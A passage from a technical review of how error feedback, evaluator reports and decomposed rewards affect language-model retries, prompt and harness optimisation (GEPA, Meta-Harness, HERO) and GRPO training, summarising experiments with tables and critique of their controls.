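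The larger difficulty is replication. In an earlier run on the same 290 cases, İşcan had already found that blind resampling and code with facts each beat bare failed code by 18 net solves. Both margins were 18 again with fresh attempts. In a separate sample of 60 cases, both margins shrank to one, and the placebo beat facts by two, reversing the earlier result. İşcan then ran a follow-up on 69 cases in which an earlier attempt had passed at least a third of the public tests, where facts ought to help most. The full message beat blind resampling by six net solves, with a p-value of 0.07, but beat the placebo by only one. A richer report, which included the values the code had produced, also beat its placebo by one.

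These follow-ups make the original 15-solve advantage look like an uncertain result on one set of tasks, but they are too small to show that the feedback's content is useless.

### The same question for prompts and weights

A report that doesn't help in a prompt might still be useful for training. *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) tested both uses on the same 40 difficult tasks with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, again with four attempts per task.

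A program learned from past failures which kinds of error mattered and used this to write repair prompts. One placebo prompt kept the layout but removed the facts about the error. Another inserted real error facts from a different task, to test whether plausible but irrelevant details work just as well.

İşcan trained an adapter, a small set of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The 1,964 training examples paired tasks and failed code with their errors. İşcan also trained a placebo adapter on the same examples with the errors shuffled among the tasks.

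| Condition | Passed the public tests, of 40 |
|---|---|
| Prompt with learned error content, updated during the run | 10 |
| Prompt with the error facts removed | 12 |
| Prompt with error facts from another task | 8 |
| Prompt with learned error content, not updated | 7 |
| Adapter trained on the correct errors | 8 |
| Adapter trained on shuffled errors | 10 |
| No adapter | 8 |

The error content did not beat its main placebo, either in the prompt or when trained into the weights. İşcan had decided in advance to credit the content only if it led to at least five more solved tasks than the placebo in the prompt, or four more in the weights. It led to two fewer in both cases.

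A trial of this size could miss a real but modest benefit. The two adapters had different outcomes on only four tasks, and İşcan states that the results are not evidence that the adapters are equivalent. The scores also come from public tests alone, because the plan was to run the hidden tests only after a positive result. In the adapter experiment, 20 of the 26 successes came in the first two attempts, before the prompts contained any error information, so it provides little evidence about whether training helps a model read a later report.

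The paper also reports that a method for dividing attempts among different prompts had seemed to improve results by six percentage points. İşcan withdrew the claim after the gain disappeared when every condition had the same number of attempts.

### Repeating a call that has just failed

İşcan's small models did worse when shown their failed code. Esmail Gumaan's experiments in *Feedback That Backfires* suggest that this is because small models tend to copy what they have just written. Six models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters chose among four possible tool calls. The average probability of the failing call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 once the call and its error message were in the prompt.

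Gumaan separated the effect of the failed call from the effect of the error message by replacing the message with a neutral reply, "Call recorded." The presence of the call accounted for 83% of the increase in repeats. Cutting the error message to the name of an error category or adding a corrective hint hardly changed the result. Quoting the failed call in the message, as many programming tools do, made another repeat more likely.

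Replacing the failed call with a description of the failure removed most of the model's tendency to repeat the call. A bare note that the first attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the call's text, not from the diagnosis. The comparison measures only whether the model repeats the failed call, not whether it finds the right one.

Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work through 24 simulated office tasks. At each step, it chose the most likely next token.

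| What happened after a failure | Tasks solved (%) | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The call and error stayed in the prompt | 42 | 31 |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat failures | 58 | 24 |
| A description replaced the call | 33 | 16 |
| The failed step disappeared from the prompt | 33 | 80 |
| The software blocked exact repeats | 42 | 8 |

Blocking repeats cut them from 31% to 8% but did not change the success rate. The instruction raised success by 17 points, or four tasks, without a statistically clear drop in repeats. Repetition was not the model's only problem, as 18% of its actions were ordinary prose where the system expected a call.

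In the fourth row, deleting the failed step restored the prompt that had produced the failure, so the agent usually made the same call again. The rejection-only prompt may have had a similar effect in the formal-logic experiment. Blind resampling is therefore a fair control only if the model samples with some randomness. Otherwise almost any message will look helpful, because it changes the prompt.

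### Accurate feedback that models fail to use

Stronger models can fail to correct an answer even after receiving an accurate explanation of the mistake. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten chances to answer each question. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini wrote an explanation of the mistake, with access to the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full worked solution. A filter hid the final answer from the model solving the problem.

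The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. Most of their improvement came in the first two to four rounds. Every model then levelled off below its target, the accuracy it would have reached by acting on all the feedback. Even the best models finished 15 to 25 points short on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

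Jiang and colleagues used another model, o4-mini, to sort Claude's remaining errors. Depending on the task and the version of Claude, o4-mini attributed 63% to 100% of them to a failure to take in clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with its labels 96% of the time. Poor feedback explained most of the rest of the errors.

Detail in the feedback matters despite this plateau, since three Llama models scored higher with detailed feedback than with binary feedback. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME 2024, a gain of 26.7 points, or eight of the 30 problems. On GPQA, it reached 96.5%, a gain of 10.6 points. Llama 4 Scout gained 33.3 points on AIME and 13.1 on GPQA, and Llama 3.3 gained 26.7 and 6.6.

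Two features of the experiment probably enlarge these gains. First, the Llama models always chose their most likely next token, which makes binary feedback a weak baseline for the reason Gumaan's agent illustrates. On multiple-choice questions, models often repeated one or two options that the feedback had already rejected. GPQA questions have four options, so an agent that never repeated a rejected answer would get every question right by its fourth attempt, even without any explanation. Second, the detailed messages could include intermediate steps from the worked solution, which give the model part of the solution as well as a diagnosis.

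The attempted remedies fit this account. Gradually increasing the randomness of the answers helped little. Jiang and colleagues then had the two Llama 4 models generate 25 answers in each round, discarded any that had already failed, and picked one of the others at random. This improved results on both multiple-choice and other tasks, but it requires generating far more answers, and the models still fell short of their targets.

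The cause of the remaining failures is unknown. Jiang and colleagues found no clear link between these failures and a model's confidence, its likely familiarity with the subject, or the number of reasoning steps a problem needed. Different models also kept failing on different questions, so the questions alone do not explain the failures.

### What separates gains from null results

**Model strength.** A message can only help a model that is able to act on it. The 8-puzzle study tests this directly by giving every model the same puzzles and kinds of feedback. Only GPT-5-Thinking gained much from added detail, though the study covers just one type of puzzle and four models. None of these studies ran a placebo trial on a large model, so it is unknown whether larger code models would beat the placebo more convincingly than those in İşcan's trials. Since a strong model may also need no diagnosis,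 as in the five-step example, it is reasonable to infer that detail helps most on tasks that a model often fails but whose error reports it understands. Blocksworld was such a task for GPT-4, but Mystery Blocksworld apparently was not. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5-Thinking, the strongest model in these experiments, so the tasks that fit this description have probably changed.

Feedback may help more when it indicates what to do instead. The TextWorld experiment tested this by adding and removing the list of legal commands while keeping the rest of the message the same. In the planning studies, it is only an inference. A Blocksworld report that a move needs an empty hand almost names the missing action, which is to put down the block. In graph colouring, a report that two connected points are both red doesn't identify a colour that would resolve the conflict, and changing one point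 may create a new conflict elsewhere. This could explain why GPT-4 gained from detail in Blocksworld but not in graph colouring, though the two domains also differ in many other ways.

For models below two billion parameters, the most direct evidence concerns the effect of showing the failed attempt in the prompt. Gumaan changed only how the failed call appeared, and İşcan compared a retry instruction with and without the failed code. However, removing the attempt is not always the best choice. İşcan's models solved 15 cases with the test facts alone and 26 when they also saw the failed code and the instruction, perhaps because the facts are hard to interpret without the program they describe.

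It is less clear whether the same harm affects large models. Stechly and colleagues compared binary feedback, which kept GPT-4's failed attempts in the prompt, with blind resampling, which left them out. With 15 attempts, binary feedback was 8 points better in the Game of 24, 8 points worse in Blocksworld, and within 2 points in the other two domains, which suggests no consistent harm. Gumaan found that the larger model in each family was less prone to repeat a failed call. A line fitted to the six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan warns against treating it as a prediction.

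## Rewriting prompts and agent code from evaluator reports

A lesson from an evaluator's report can outlast a single retry if it goes into a standing prompt or the harness code. The usual method is to run the current prompt or code on a batch of tasks, collect the evaluator's reports, ask a language model (the editor) for a revision, and keep the revision if it scores better. The model's weights don't change. EGL-SCA updates its instructions and tools this way.

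A prompt or agent code is harder to correct than a single attempt, because the editor has to find a rule that covers many tasks without causing failures on those the agent already solves.

### How GEPA revises a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, improve systems that call a language model in several steps, each with its own prompt. Their method, Genetic-Pareto, keeps a pool of versions of the system and repeats five steps:

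1. It picks one version from the pool and one of that version's prompts.
2. It runs the version on a few training tasks and records the inputs, outputs and reasoning of each step.
3. The evaluator returns a score for each task, plus the text it produced on the way to that score, such as a compiler error or a list of failed criteria.
4. The editor reads the prompt, the record, the scores and the text, and writes a new prompt.
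5. The new version runs on the same tasks. If its average score is higher, it joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on a separate validation set.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the version with the best average on the validation set.

The first step chooses a version using a form of Pareto selection. For each validation task, GEPA records which versions score highest. It discards any version that another one dominates, then picks one of the rest with probability proportional to the number of tasks it leads. Suppose version A solves tasks 1, 2 and 3, version B solves 1 and 2, and version C solves only task 4. GEPA discards B, then picks A with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4. A greedy search would always pick A and might never use what C does differently.

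One of the prompts is for writing a second search query when a question needs facts from two documents. The original was one line naming the inputs and the output. The evolved prompt explains that the first search usually covers only one part of the question, and that the second query should target what is missing instead of paraphrasing the question. In its example, the summary gives the population of a small parish, but the question asks about the wider region.

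Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses only scores, on the Qwen3 8B model. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on each benchmark, where a rollout is one run of the system and its evaluation.

| Benchmark | Original | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-document questions) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
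| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six benchmarks and by six points on average. The paper's best-known claim, that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer rollouts, comes from IFBench and is based only on the 678 rollouts GEPA took to find its best prompt. GRPO finished below its starting point on that benchmark, so the ratio compares GEPA with a failed training run. Measured by total budget, GEPA used between 3.4 and 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO.

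GEPA used most of its rollouts for validation, where it selects prompt versions by score and the editor reads nothing from the runs. It reached its best prompts after 79 to 737 rollouts on training tasks.

An early experiment with GPT-4o suggests that lessons stored in a prompt can help more than repeated retries. The agent wrote code for an AMD chip and was scored on how much of the chip's vector hardware the code used. When it could revise its code up to ten times using compiler errors and performance data, it averaged 4.25%. With a prompt evolved by GEPA, the same agent averaged 26.85%. However, during GEPA's search, the evaluator had used the errors to look up relevant pages of technical manuals, so the prompt also contained knowledge that the plain agent lacked. Giving the agent the manuals directly raised its average to 16.33%. GEPA had also evolved the prompt on the same tasks used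 in the test.

### What one reward hides about two molecules

Feedback Descent, a similar method described in Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say*, has a simpler loop. An evaluator writes feedback on each new candidate. The editor then reads the best candidates and all the feedback so far, and proposes another candidate. The loop keeps a small group of leading candidates and can keep improving for up to 1,000 rounds.

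One application is drug design, where the candidate is a molecule written as a line of text. A docking simulator estimates how strongly the molecule binds to a target protein. The post compares two candidates for a protein that some heart drugs block. The second is metoprolol, a widely prescribed drug that blocks this protein.

| | Molecule 1 | Molecule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 5.037 | 4.236 |
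| Docking score (lower means stronger binding) | −6.8 | −7.1 |
| Drug-likeness (0 to 1) | 0.824 | 0.714 |
| Basic amine groups | 0 | 1 |
| Rotatable bonds | 1 | 9 |
| LogP (higher means less soluble in water) | 4.3 | 1.6 |

Molecule 1 gets the higher reward, although it binds less strongly. Both rewards are consistent with the negated docking score minus ten times the gap between drug-likeness and 1. By that formula, molecule 1 gains 1.1 points for drug-likeness and loses 0.3 for binding, but the rewards give the learner only the net difference of 0.8.

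Reporting the two numbers separately would be enough to reveal this trade-off, but the other rows also suggest how to address it. The amine in molecule 2 can form a salt bridge, an attraction between opposite charges, with the protein, so a chemist might keep the rigid ring of molecule 1 and add an amine. This is only a hypothesis, because the molecules differ in several other ways and their docking scores are close, but the next docking run can test it.

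Feedback Descent needed on average 3.8 times fewer docking calls than REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method designed for molecules. For several target proteins, it found molecules that scored above the 99.9th percentile of a database of 260,000 compounds. In prompt optimisation, it did about as well as GEPA and better than GRPO.

### More than the feedback changed

These results show that an editor with reports can learn more efficiently than reinforcement learning with scores, but not how much of the advantage comes from the reports, because the two methods also differ in other ways. GRPO changes weights, while GEPA changes a prompt and keeps a pool of alternatives. The editor in Feedback Descent is a language model whose training may have covered a good deal of chemistry, possibly including how metoprolol works. The feedback on a molecule can also include similar compounds from a database.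 Counting only docking calls also leaves out the compute used to run the editor.

GEPA's gains depend partly on its search method. When Agrawal and colleagues replaced Pareto selection with a greedy rule that always revises the best version, and kept the rest of GEPA unchanged, the average gain over the original prompts on four of the benchmarks fell from 12.4 points to 6.1. The full version of GEPA beat GRPO by 10.1 points on those benchmarks, and the greedy version, which used the same reports, still beat it by 3.8.

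The results were similar for a second model, GPT-4.1 mini. MIPROv2, which uses scores to choose instructions and worked examples, averaged 58.7. TextGrad and Trace, which revise text from written feedback, averaged 59.1 and 56.3, while GEPA averaged 65.2. Written feedback alone was evidently not enough to beat a good search guided by scores.

### What the editor needs to see

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in *Meta-Harness*, keeping the search and the editor the same and varying what the editor could read. Their system rewrites the harness, including the code that controls what gets stored, retrieved and put in the prompt. The editor is Claude Code, a coding agent, running the model Opus 4.6. Each harness it has tried has a folder with the source code, scores and execution traces, which record the prompts, tool calls and outputs of each run. The editor searches these folders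 with terminal commands because they are too large to fit in a prompt. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files before each proposal.

The test used text classification, in which a model learns from labelled examples to predict criminal charges, diseases or the ingredients of a chemical reaction. A full search generated 40 candidate harnesses. The editor could read the source code in all three conditions.

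| What the editor could read besides the code | Median accuracy | Best accuracy | Harnesses that beat a prompt without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 34.6 | 41.3 | 26 |
| Scores and written summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 | 23 |
| Scores and full traces | 50.0 | 56.7 | 39 |

The median harness with full traces was better than the best one from either of the other conditions. Lee and colleagues also tried independent revisions of the starting harness, the counterpart of blind resampling. These had a median of 34.0 and a best result of 44.2. An editor that could study the code and scores of every earlier attempt therefore did no better than one that started afresh each time, with or without the summaries.

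Summaries can mislead because their writer has to decide what matters before anyone knows what caused the failure. A harness may drop an example from memory early on, and the error appears only when a similar case arrives many steps later. Suppose a model keeps confusing fraud with embezzlement. A summary might accurately report that it mixes up similar charges, which wrongly suggests adding an instruction to read more carefully. The trace would show that the prompt never contained an example of embezzlement, because the memory code had discarded it.

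Comparing several attempts can also reveal a cause of failure that no single summary contains. In a search on command-line tasks, the first two proposals each combined a sensible code fix with a rewritten prompt, and both lowered the score. The editor identified the shared prompt change as the likely cause and tested the fixes without it. It later moved to a safer change that only added to the harness, which became the search's best candidate.

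The ablation has limits. Its medians are calculated across harnesses within a search, which build on one another, so they do not measure how much the result would vary if the search ran again. The accuracies come from the tasks that guided the search. On separate test data, the harness that Lee and colleagues selected scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-designed one. Traces also contain the prompts, so the editor sees what the tasks look like as well as what went wrong. Traces from unrelated failures would be a useful placebo, like the shuffled errors in İşcan's trials. The experiment also tested only one kind of summary.

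### A matching table that is not a replication

Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026), in *MoMHa*, report nearly the same pattern. Their system also uses Claude Code to rewrite a harness, but it aims for accuracy, safety and low token use together. In one table, the best accuracy on text classification is 41.0 with scores only, 34.9 with scores and summaries, and 57.0 with full traces.

These figures are too close to the earlier ones to count as independent evidence. The first and last equal the best accuracies in *Meta-Harness*, 41.3 and 56.7, rounded to whole numbers. The middle one equals the *Meta-Harness* median for summaries, although the table presents all three as best results. The figures also don't fit the rest of the paper they appear in. The search used 50 examples, so the accuracy of a single run should be a multiple of two percentage points, which 41 and 57 are not. Elsewhere, the system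 averages 73.0% on text classification across 12 models, well above the 57.0% that the table gives as its best result.

Mukherjee and Tanjim did test the question in a different experiment, where they replaced the traces with a single reward and ran the search again. The result was much less favourable to traces. Average accuracy over 17 kinds of task was 64.1% with traces and 63.9% without. Accuracy was higher with traces on ten of the 17 and lower on seven, with differences as large as 8.8 points in one direction and 10.6 in the other. On the three safety tasks, which require a model to refuse some users' requests without refusing everyone's, the average was 78.1% with traces and 75.4% without.

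The editor may have done so well without traces because of its instructions, though the evidence is mixed. For each kind of task, it received a file listing common failures and promising strategies, such as drafting an answer and then checking it. An editor with such a list needs less diagnosis, much as an agent with a list of legal moves does. When the researchers emptied the files for two kinds of task but kept the traces, the combined score fell by 6% on one and rose by 20% on the other.

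### More reliable or more capable?

A better harness might help a model solve problems that were out of its reach, or solve more reliably the problems it could already solve sometimes. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) call the first effect expansion and the second elicitation. To separate the two, they ran each system up to 128 times on every task. The success rate on one attempt measures reliability, and coverage, the share of tasks solved at least once in many attempts, measures reach.

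One experiment used Meta-Harness to optimise a harness for GPT-OSS-20B on the same three classification datasets, and compared the optimised harness with the original harness on the same model and on the larger GPT-OSS-120B.

| Success (%) | Original, 20B | Optimised, 20B | Original, 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges, one attempt | 18.9 | 44.0 | 28.0 |
| Criminal charges, 64 attempts | 53.0 | 56.0 | 60.0 |
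| Diseases, one attempt | 82.1 | 84.7 | 85.1 |
| Diseases, 64 attempts | 95.8 | 94.8 | 95.8 |
| Reaction ingredients, one attempt | 6.3 | 9.6 | 16.9 |
| Reaction ingredients, 64 attempts | 28.0 | 32.0 | 35.0 |

On criminal charges, success on one attempt more than doubled, but coverage rose by only three points. The new harness solved seven cases that the old one never had, but failed to solve four that the old one had. Of the 25.1-point gain on a single attempt, 21.0 points came from cases that the old harness had already solved at least once. The gain is therefore mostly elicitation, which is still valuable to anyone who gets only one attempt. Studies of reinforcement learning have found the same pattern, so this weakness is not specific to rewriting text.

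Interactive tasks left more room for expansion, because a harness can change what information the model obtains. One HotpotQA question was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness repeated the question as its second search query and never found the article it needed in 128 runs. The optimised harness searched for the name it had just found, George Litto, which led it to the article in 125 of 128 runs and to the correct answer in 122. GEPA's evolved prompt, which contains the same lesson, raised GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on HotpotQA from 38% to 69%.

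Hard questions benefited less. On the hardest part of HotpotQA, coverage with Qwen3-8B was 70.7% before optimisation and between 70.7% and 73.2% afterwards, while the larger Qwen3-32B reached 78.1% with the original harness. Kim and colleagues then ran the optimisation with more hard questions. Single-attempt success rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, but coverage stayed at 73.2%. The percentages imply only 41 hard questions, so the remaining gap to the larger model is two questions. Coverage rose more clearly on hard tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%.

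### Lessons about the task and lessons about the grader

Some of what an editor learns is how to format the answer. Kim and colleagues found that exact matching rejected "Marcy Playground was formed first" because the reference answer was only the band's name. Under exact matching, Qwen3-32B scored below Qwen3-8B on a single attempt, but it scored higher than Qwen3-8B when the scorer accepted full sentences. An editor that reads such failures can raise the score by asking for shorter answers.

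Rules of this kind can hurt results on other datasets. The optimised classification harness selected its prompt by the number and length of the labels. One prompt allowed several labels at once, which suits criminal cases with more than one charge. The harness also selected that prompt for a dataset of bank customers' questions, where each question has exactly one label, and the model sometimes gave two. On three new datasets, the optimised harness had coverage 6 to 11 points lower than the original.

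The prompt that *HERO* (Lu, Ossowski and colleagues, 2026) evolved for writing database queries contains both kinds of lesson. One instruction is to join tables on all the necessary keys, which is good practice anywhere. Another is to return a full name as separate columns if the database stores it that way, which is more a convention about the expected answer.

In each round, HERO's editor receives 32 failed and 32 successful programs, along with the results of running them, so that it can preserve what works while fixing what fails. It then proposes four new prompts. The system compares each with the current prompt on separate tasks, counting a fix as +1 and a newly broken task as −1, and accepts the best one only if its average score is above 0.01. Filters also reject prompts that copy details from the reference answers.

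Another way to test what the editor needs is to remove the example programs from this process but keep the search. The model was GPT-5, and the figures are averages of three runs.

| Programs the editor read per round | Database queries (BIRD-SQL) | Python (BigCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 59.4 | 47.9 |
| None | 59.2 | 50.1 |
| 8 failed, 8 successful | 62.4 | 51.5 |
| 32 failed, 32 successful | 63.6 | 52.6 |
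| 64 failed, 64 successful | 63.2 | 51.4 |

When the editor saw no concrete cases, the search gained nothing on database queries and kept about half of its gain in Python. Eight cases of each kind recovered most of the loss, and increasing the number from 32 to 64 did not help. In the same study, Meta-Harness, which offers its editor the full traces, scored below the original prompt on both benchmarks. However, it ran for only 4 to 11 rounds, compared with 20 in the original experiments, and used a different model as its editor.

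When the editor saw successful programs as well as failures, accepted prompts fixed 2.10 tasks for every one they broke, averaged over four benchmarks, compared with 1.81 when it saw only failures. The exception was BigCodeBench, where showing only failures did slightly better.

How much a stored lesson helps also depends on what the model already does well. With the newer GPT-5.4, HERO's prompt still added 4.8 points on BIRD-SQL. But on BigCodeBench, where GPT-5.4 started from a higher score than the older model, the gain shrank from 4.7 points to 0.2.

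Some errors are too specific to fix in a shared prompt, so HERO's second stage corrects individual programs and leaves the prompt unchanged. In up to three actions, the model can run its program, inspect the database or look up solved examples. The system accepts a revision only if it runs and the evidence supports the change. With GPT-5, this stage added between 1.2 and 4.4 points on the four benchmarks. Dynamic Cheatsheet instead writes lessons from each new task into a shared memory, without knowing whether the answers were correct. When Lu and colleagues added it to the same optimised prompts, scores fell on all four benchmarks.

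## Rewards split by component or by step

GRPO can train a model's weights on a verifier's report only after a designer turns the report into one or more scores. Those scores can keep some of the report's structure if the designer gives partial credit for each check that an attempt passes, scores every step, or traces each check's result back to the actions that determined it.

### Partial credit

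A composite reward is a weighted sum of component scores:

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ

Suppose the four failed attempts at the four-city tour form one group, and that a valid format earns 0.2, a legal tour another 0.3 and the cheapest tour another 0.5. The answer without a tour and the crashed run still get 0, the tour that repeats B gets 0.2, and the legal tour that costs 21 gets 0.5. The mean is 0.175, so the legal tour has an advantage of +0.325. Unlike a pass-or-fail reward, this gives GRPO a signal, but it reinforces a tour that is not the cheapest.

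*RL-STRUCT* (Hu and Wu, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B to write recipes as JSON, with separate reward components for including the required keys, formatting, producing output that a parser accepts, and matching the wording of a reference recipe, plus a penalty for unsuitable length. The trained model wrote valid JSON 92.1% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the same model fine-tuned on example answers.

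Each component of Hu and Wu's reward mainly improved the property it measured. When they removed only the parser's score, the share of outputs that were valid JSON fell to 68.3%. When they removed only the score for required keys, 90.5% of outputs were still valid, but structural accuracy fell from 89.7% to 45.6%. They did not train a model on a single pass-or-fail reward, so the gain from splitting the reward is unknown.

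Partial credit can also come from a checklist when no program can judge the whole answer. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) extract a checklist from each instruction and score the response on every item. In their experiments, the checklist reward consistently improved Qwen2.5-7B, while other automatic feedback gave mixed results. For example, training on a general reward model's preferences lowered the model's average on FollowBench, a test of following detailed instructions, from 71.4 to 69.5.

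*Check Your Work* (Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) compares checklists written for each prompt with a single overall score from a judge model. Its method turns a checklist into a reward by giving more weight to the items that best distinguish the candidate answers. If all the candidates are polite, for example, a politeness item cannot help rank them. With Qwen3-8B, the method improved the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended requests, by 11.8%, and it outperformed both overall reward models and earlier checklist methods. The method changes both the checklist and its weighting, so that figure does not isolate the effect of splitting the score.

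### Two failures with the same sum

Adding the components together discards the information about which ones failed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VICT*, describe several ways to fail a simulated household task, in which the agent must heat an egg and put it on the countertop. One agent puts the egg on the countertop without heating it. Another heats the egg but puts it in the sink. Suppose a composite reward gives a third of a point for each part of the task:

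| Attempt | Takes the egg | Heats it | Puts it on the countertop | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold egg on the countertop | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Hot egg in the sink | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

If the group also contains one success and one attempt that never finds the egg, the mean reward is 7/12. The other two failures each have an advantage of +1/12, which GRPO applies to every action in them. Training therefore makes the agent slightly more likely to serve a cold egg or to put a hot one in the sink.

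Different weights would separate these two attempts, but other combinations would still tie. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training image-captioning models, proves that summing the rewards before comparing attempts always maps many combinations to the same advantage. *GDPO* (2026) proposes comparing the attempts on each component first and adding the results afterwards:

advantage of attempt i = Σₖ (rᵢₖ − μₖ) / σₖ

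Here rᵢₖ is the attempt's score on component k, and μₖ and σₖ are the group's mean and standard deviation on that component. A further step rescales the total across the training batch.

This doesn't separate the two failures in the group above. Two of the four attempts heated the egg and two put it on the countertop, so each failure's two component scores cancel. If the group has two failures with a cold egg, one failure with a hot egg and one success, the sums are −0.42 for each cold egg and −0.73 for the hot one. The hot egg scores worse only because most of the group got the placement right.

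Separate normalisation does keep a component with high variance from dominating the sum. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music notation into programs, notes that this can happen even when the designer gives the other components substantial weight. However, *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that separate normalisation still weights the components implicitly, so conflicting goals can interfere in the update. Separate normalisation also still gives every action in an attempt the same number.

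### A score for every step

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, score each action with a program that can already solve the task:

- **+1** if the solver would choose the action, or considers it equally good;
- **0** if the action is legal but not one the solver prefers;
- **−1** if the action is illegal or the program cannot read it.

At each step, the model proposes four actions from the same position. An action's advantage is its score minus the mean score of the four, before rescaling across the batch. The system then carries out one of the highest-scoring proposals and repeats from the new position.

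This rule corrects the two failures in the egg task separately, if we leave out walking and opening doors. Suppose the agent is holding a cold egg, and one proposal is to heat it while the other three are to put it on the countertop. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so heating gets an advantage of +0.75 and each premature placement gets −0.25. Once the egg is hot, putting it on the countertop scores 1 and putting it in the sink scores 0. Taking the egg still gets credit in both attempts.

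Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B separately on Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, and on Sudoku and Minesweeper. One baseline, VinePPO, estimates the value of a step by having the model continue from it several times.

| Success (%) | Sokoban | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| GRPO, final result only | 12.2 | 29.0 | 4.2 |
| VinePPO | 6.8 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
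| Verifiable process rewards | 28.4 | 80.6 | 32.6 |

The gains over GRPO are 16 to 52 points, but the methods used different amounts of computation. Carrying out the best of four proposals also steers the model towards positions from which it can succeed. In Sokoban, a version with only the step scores, without this steering or the comparison of actions from the same position, still reached 22.6%, so most of the gain there remained.

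The scores also need to be reliable. When Yuan and colleagues randomly swapped the +1 and 0 labels of legal moves, success in Sokoban fell to 14.6% with 20% of labels swapped and to 16.8% with 40%. The second result is surprisingly high, since labels that are wrong 40% of the time give little information about which move is best. The penalty for illegal moves, which was left unchanged, may explain part of the remaining gain.

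Few real tasks come with a solver, so for customer-service tasks in τ²-bench, Yuan and colleagues used a stronger language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to supply reference actions. Trained with these actions, Qwen3-8B solved 46.4% of held-out airline tasks and 55.3% of held-out retail tasks, compared with 34.8% and 43.4% after GRPO. In telecom, a domain not used in training, it solved 22.5%, close to the 20.2% it solved before training.

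### Separate scores for parts of one answer

A single response can also contain several lines of reasoning that deserve different scores. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown given some premises. The model writes one path of reasoning for each possibility, then a final answer. The paths for "true" and "false" include formal proofs, which the proof checker Lean 4 accepts or rejects. The "unknown" path has no proof, because failing to prove a statement does not show that no proof exists.

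Each token in a path receives

advantage = A(whole response) + λ × A(path)

The first term depends on the final answer and the format. The second depends on whether the path's judgement is right, whether its proof passes, and whether the judgement agrees with the proof and the final answer. λ sets the weight of the path's score. Suppose a statement is true and the model's final answer is "true", but the proof in its "true" path fails. The response gets full credit for its answer, while the "true" path gets 1 for its judgement, 0 for its proof and 0 for consistency.

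The complete system beat the strongest baselines by an average of 1.83 points with Qwen3-8B, 5.00 with Llama-3.1-8B and 6.39 with Qwen3-4B across six logic benchmarks. These figures include up to three rounds of proof repair at test time. Without the repairs, Qwen3-8B scored 93.67% with the path scores, 0.97 points above the 92.70% it scored with ordinary GRPO. Training with random rewards also raised it from 90.00% to 91.94%, so this setting left little room to measure the benefit of any reward.

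A more informative test kept the path scores but changed which tokens received them.

| Where the path scores went (Qwen3-8B) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (ordinary GRPO) | 92.70 |
| The matching path | 93.67 |
| The whole response | 90.76 |
| A random stretch of text of the same length | 86.86 |
| The "true" and "false" paths, swapped | 72.75 |

Applying path scores to the whole response gave worse results than using no path scores. The scores helped only when each was applied to the right part of the response, and misplacing them hurt results much more than placing them correctly helped.

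### Tracing the final result back to actions

Li and colleagues' method, Verifier-Instrumented Credit Tracing (VICT), doesn't need a solver that knows the best next action. It uses the checks inside the program that scores the final result:

1. The system splits the verifier into separate checks, such as whether the agent holds an egg and whether the egg is hot. It accepts the split only if the checks together reproduce the original score.
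2. It links each check to the actions that changed the relevant fact, revealed it, made a final commitment or broke a rule.
3. For a failed attempt, it looks for a small set of checks that would raise the score if they had passed. This requires only a recalculation of the score, with no new attempts.
4. It divides the credit or blame for each of these checks among the linked actions. If the evidence is missing or ambiguous, it makes no correction.

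The final formula keeps the usual GRPO advantage and adds a limited correction:

advantage of an action = advantage of the attempt + λ × clip(correction, −c, c)

The clip keeps the correction between −c and c. By default, λ makes a typical correction about half the size of a typical attempt's advantage. If the cold-egg attempt has an advantage of −0.25, the advantage for taking the egg might become −0.125 and the advantage for putting it down cold might become −0.375. Training still discourages the useful action, but less than the mistake.

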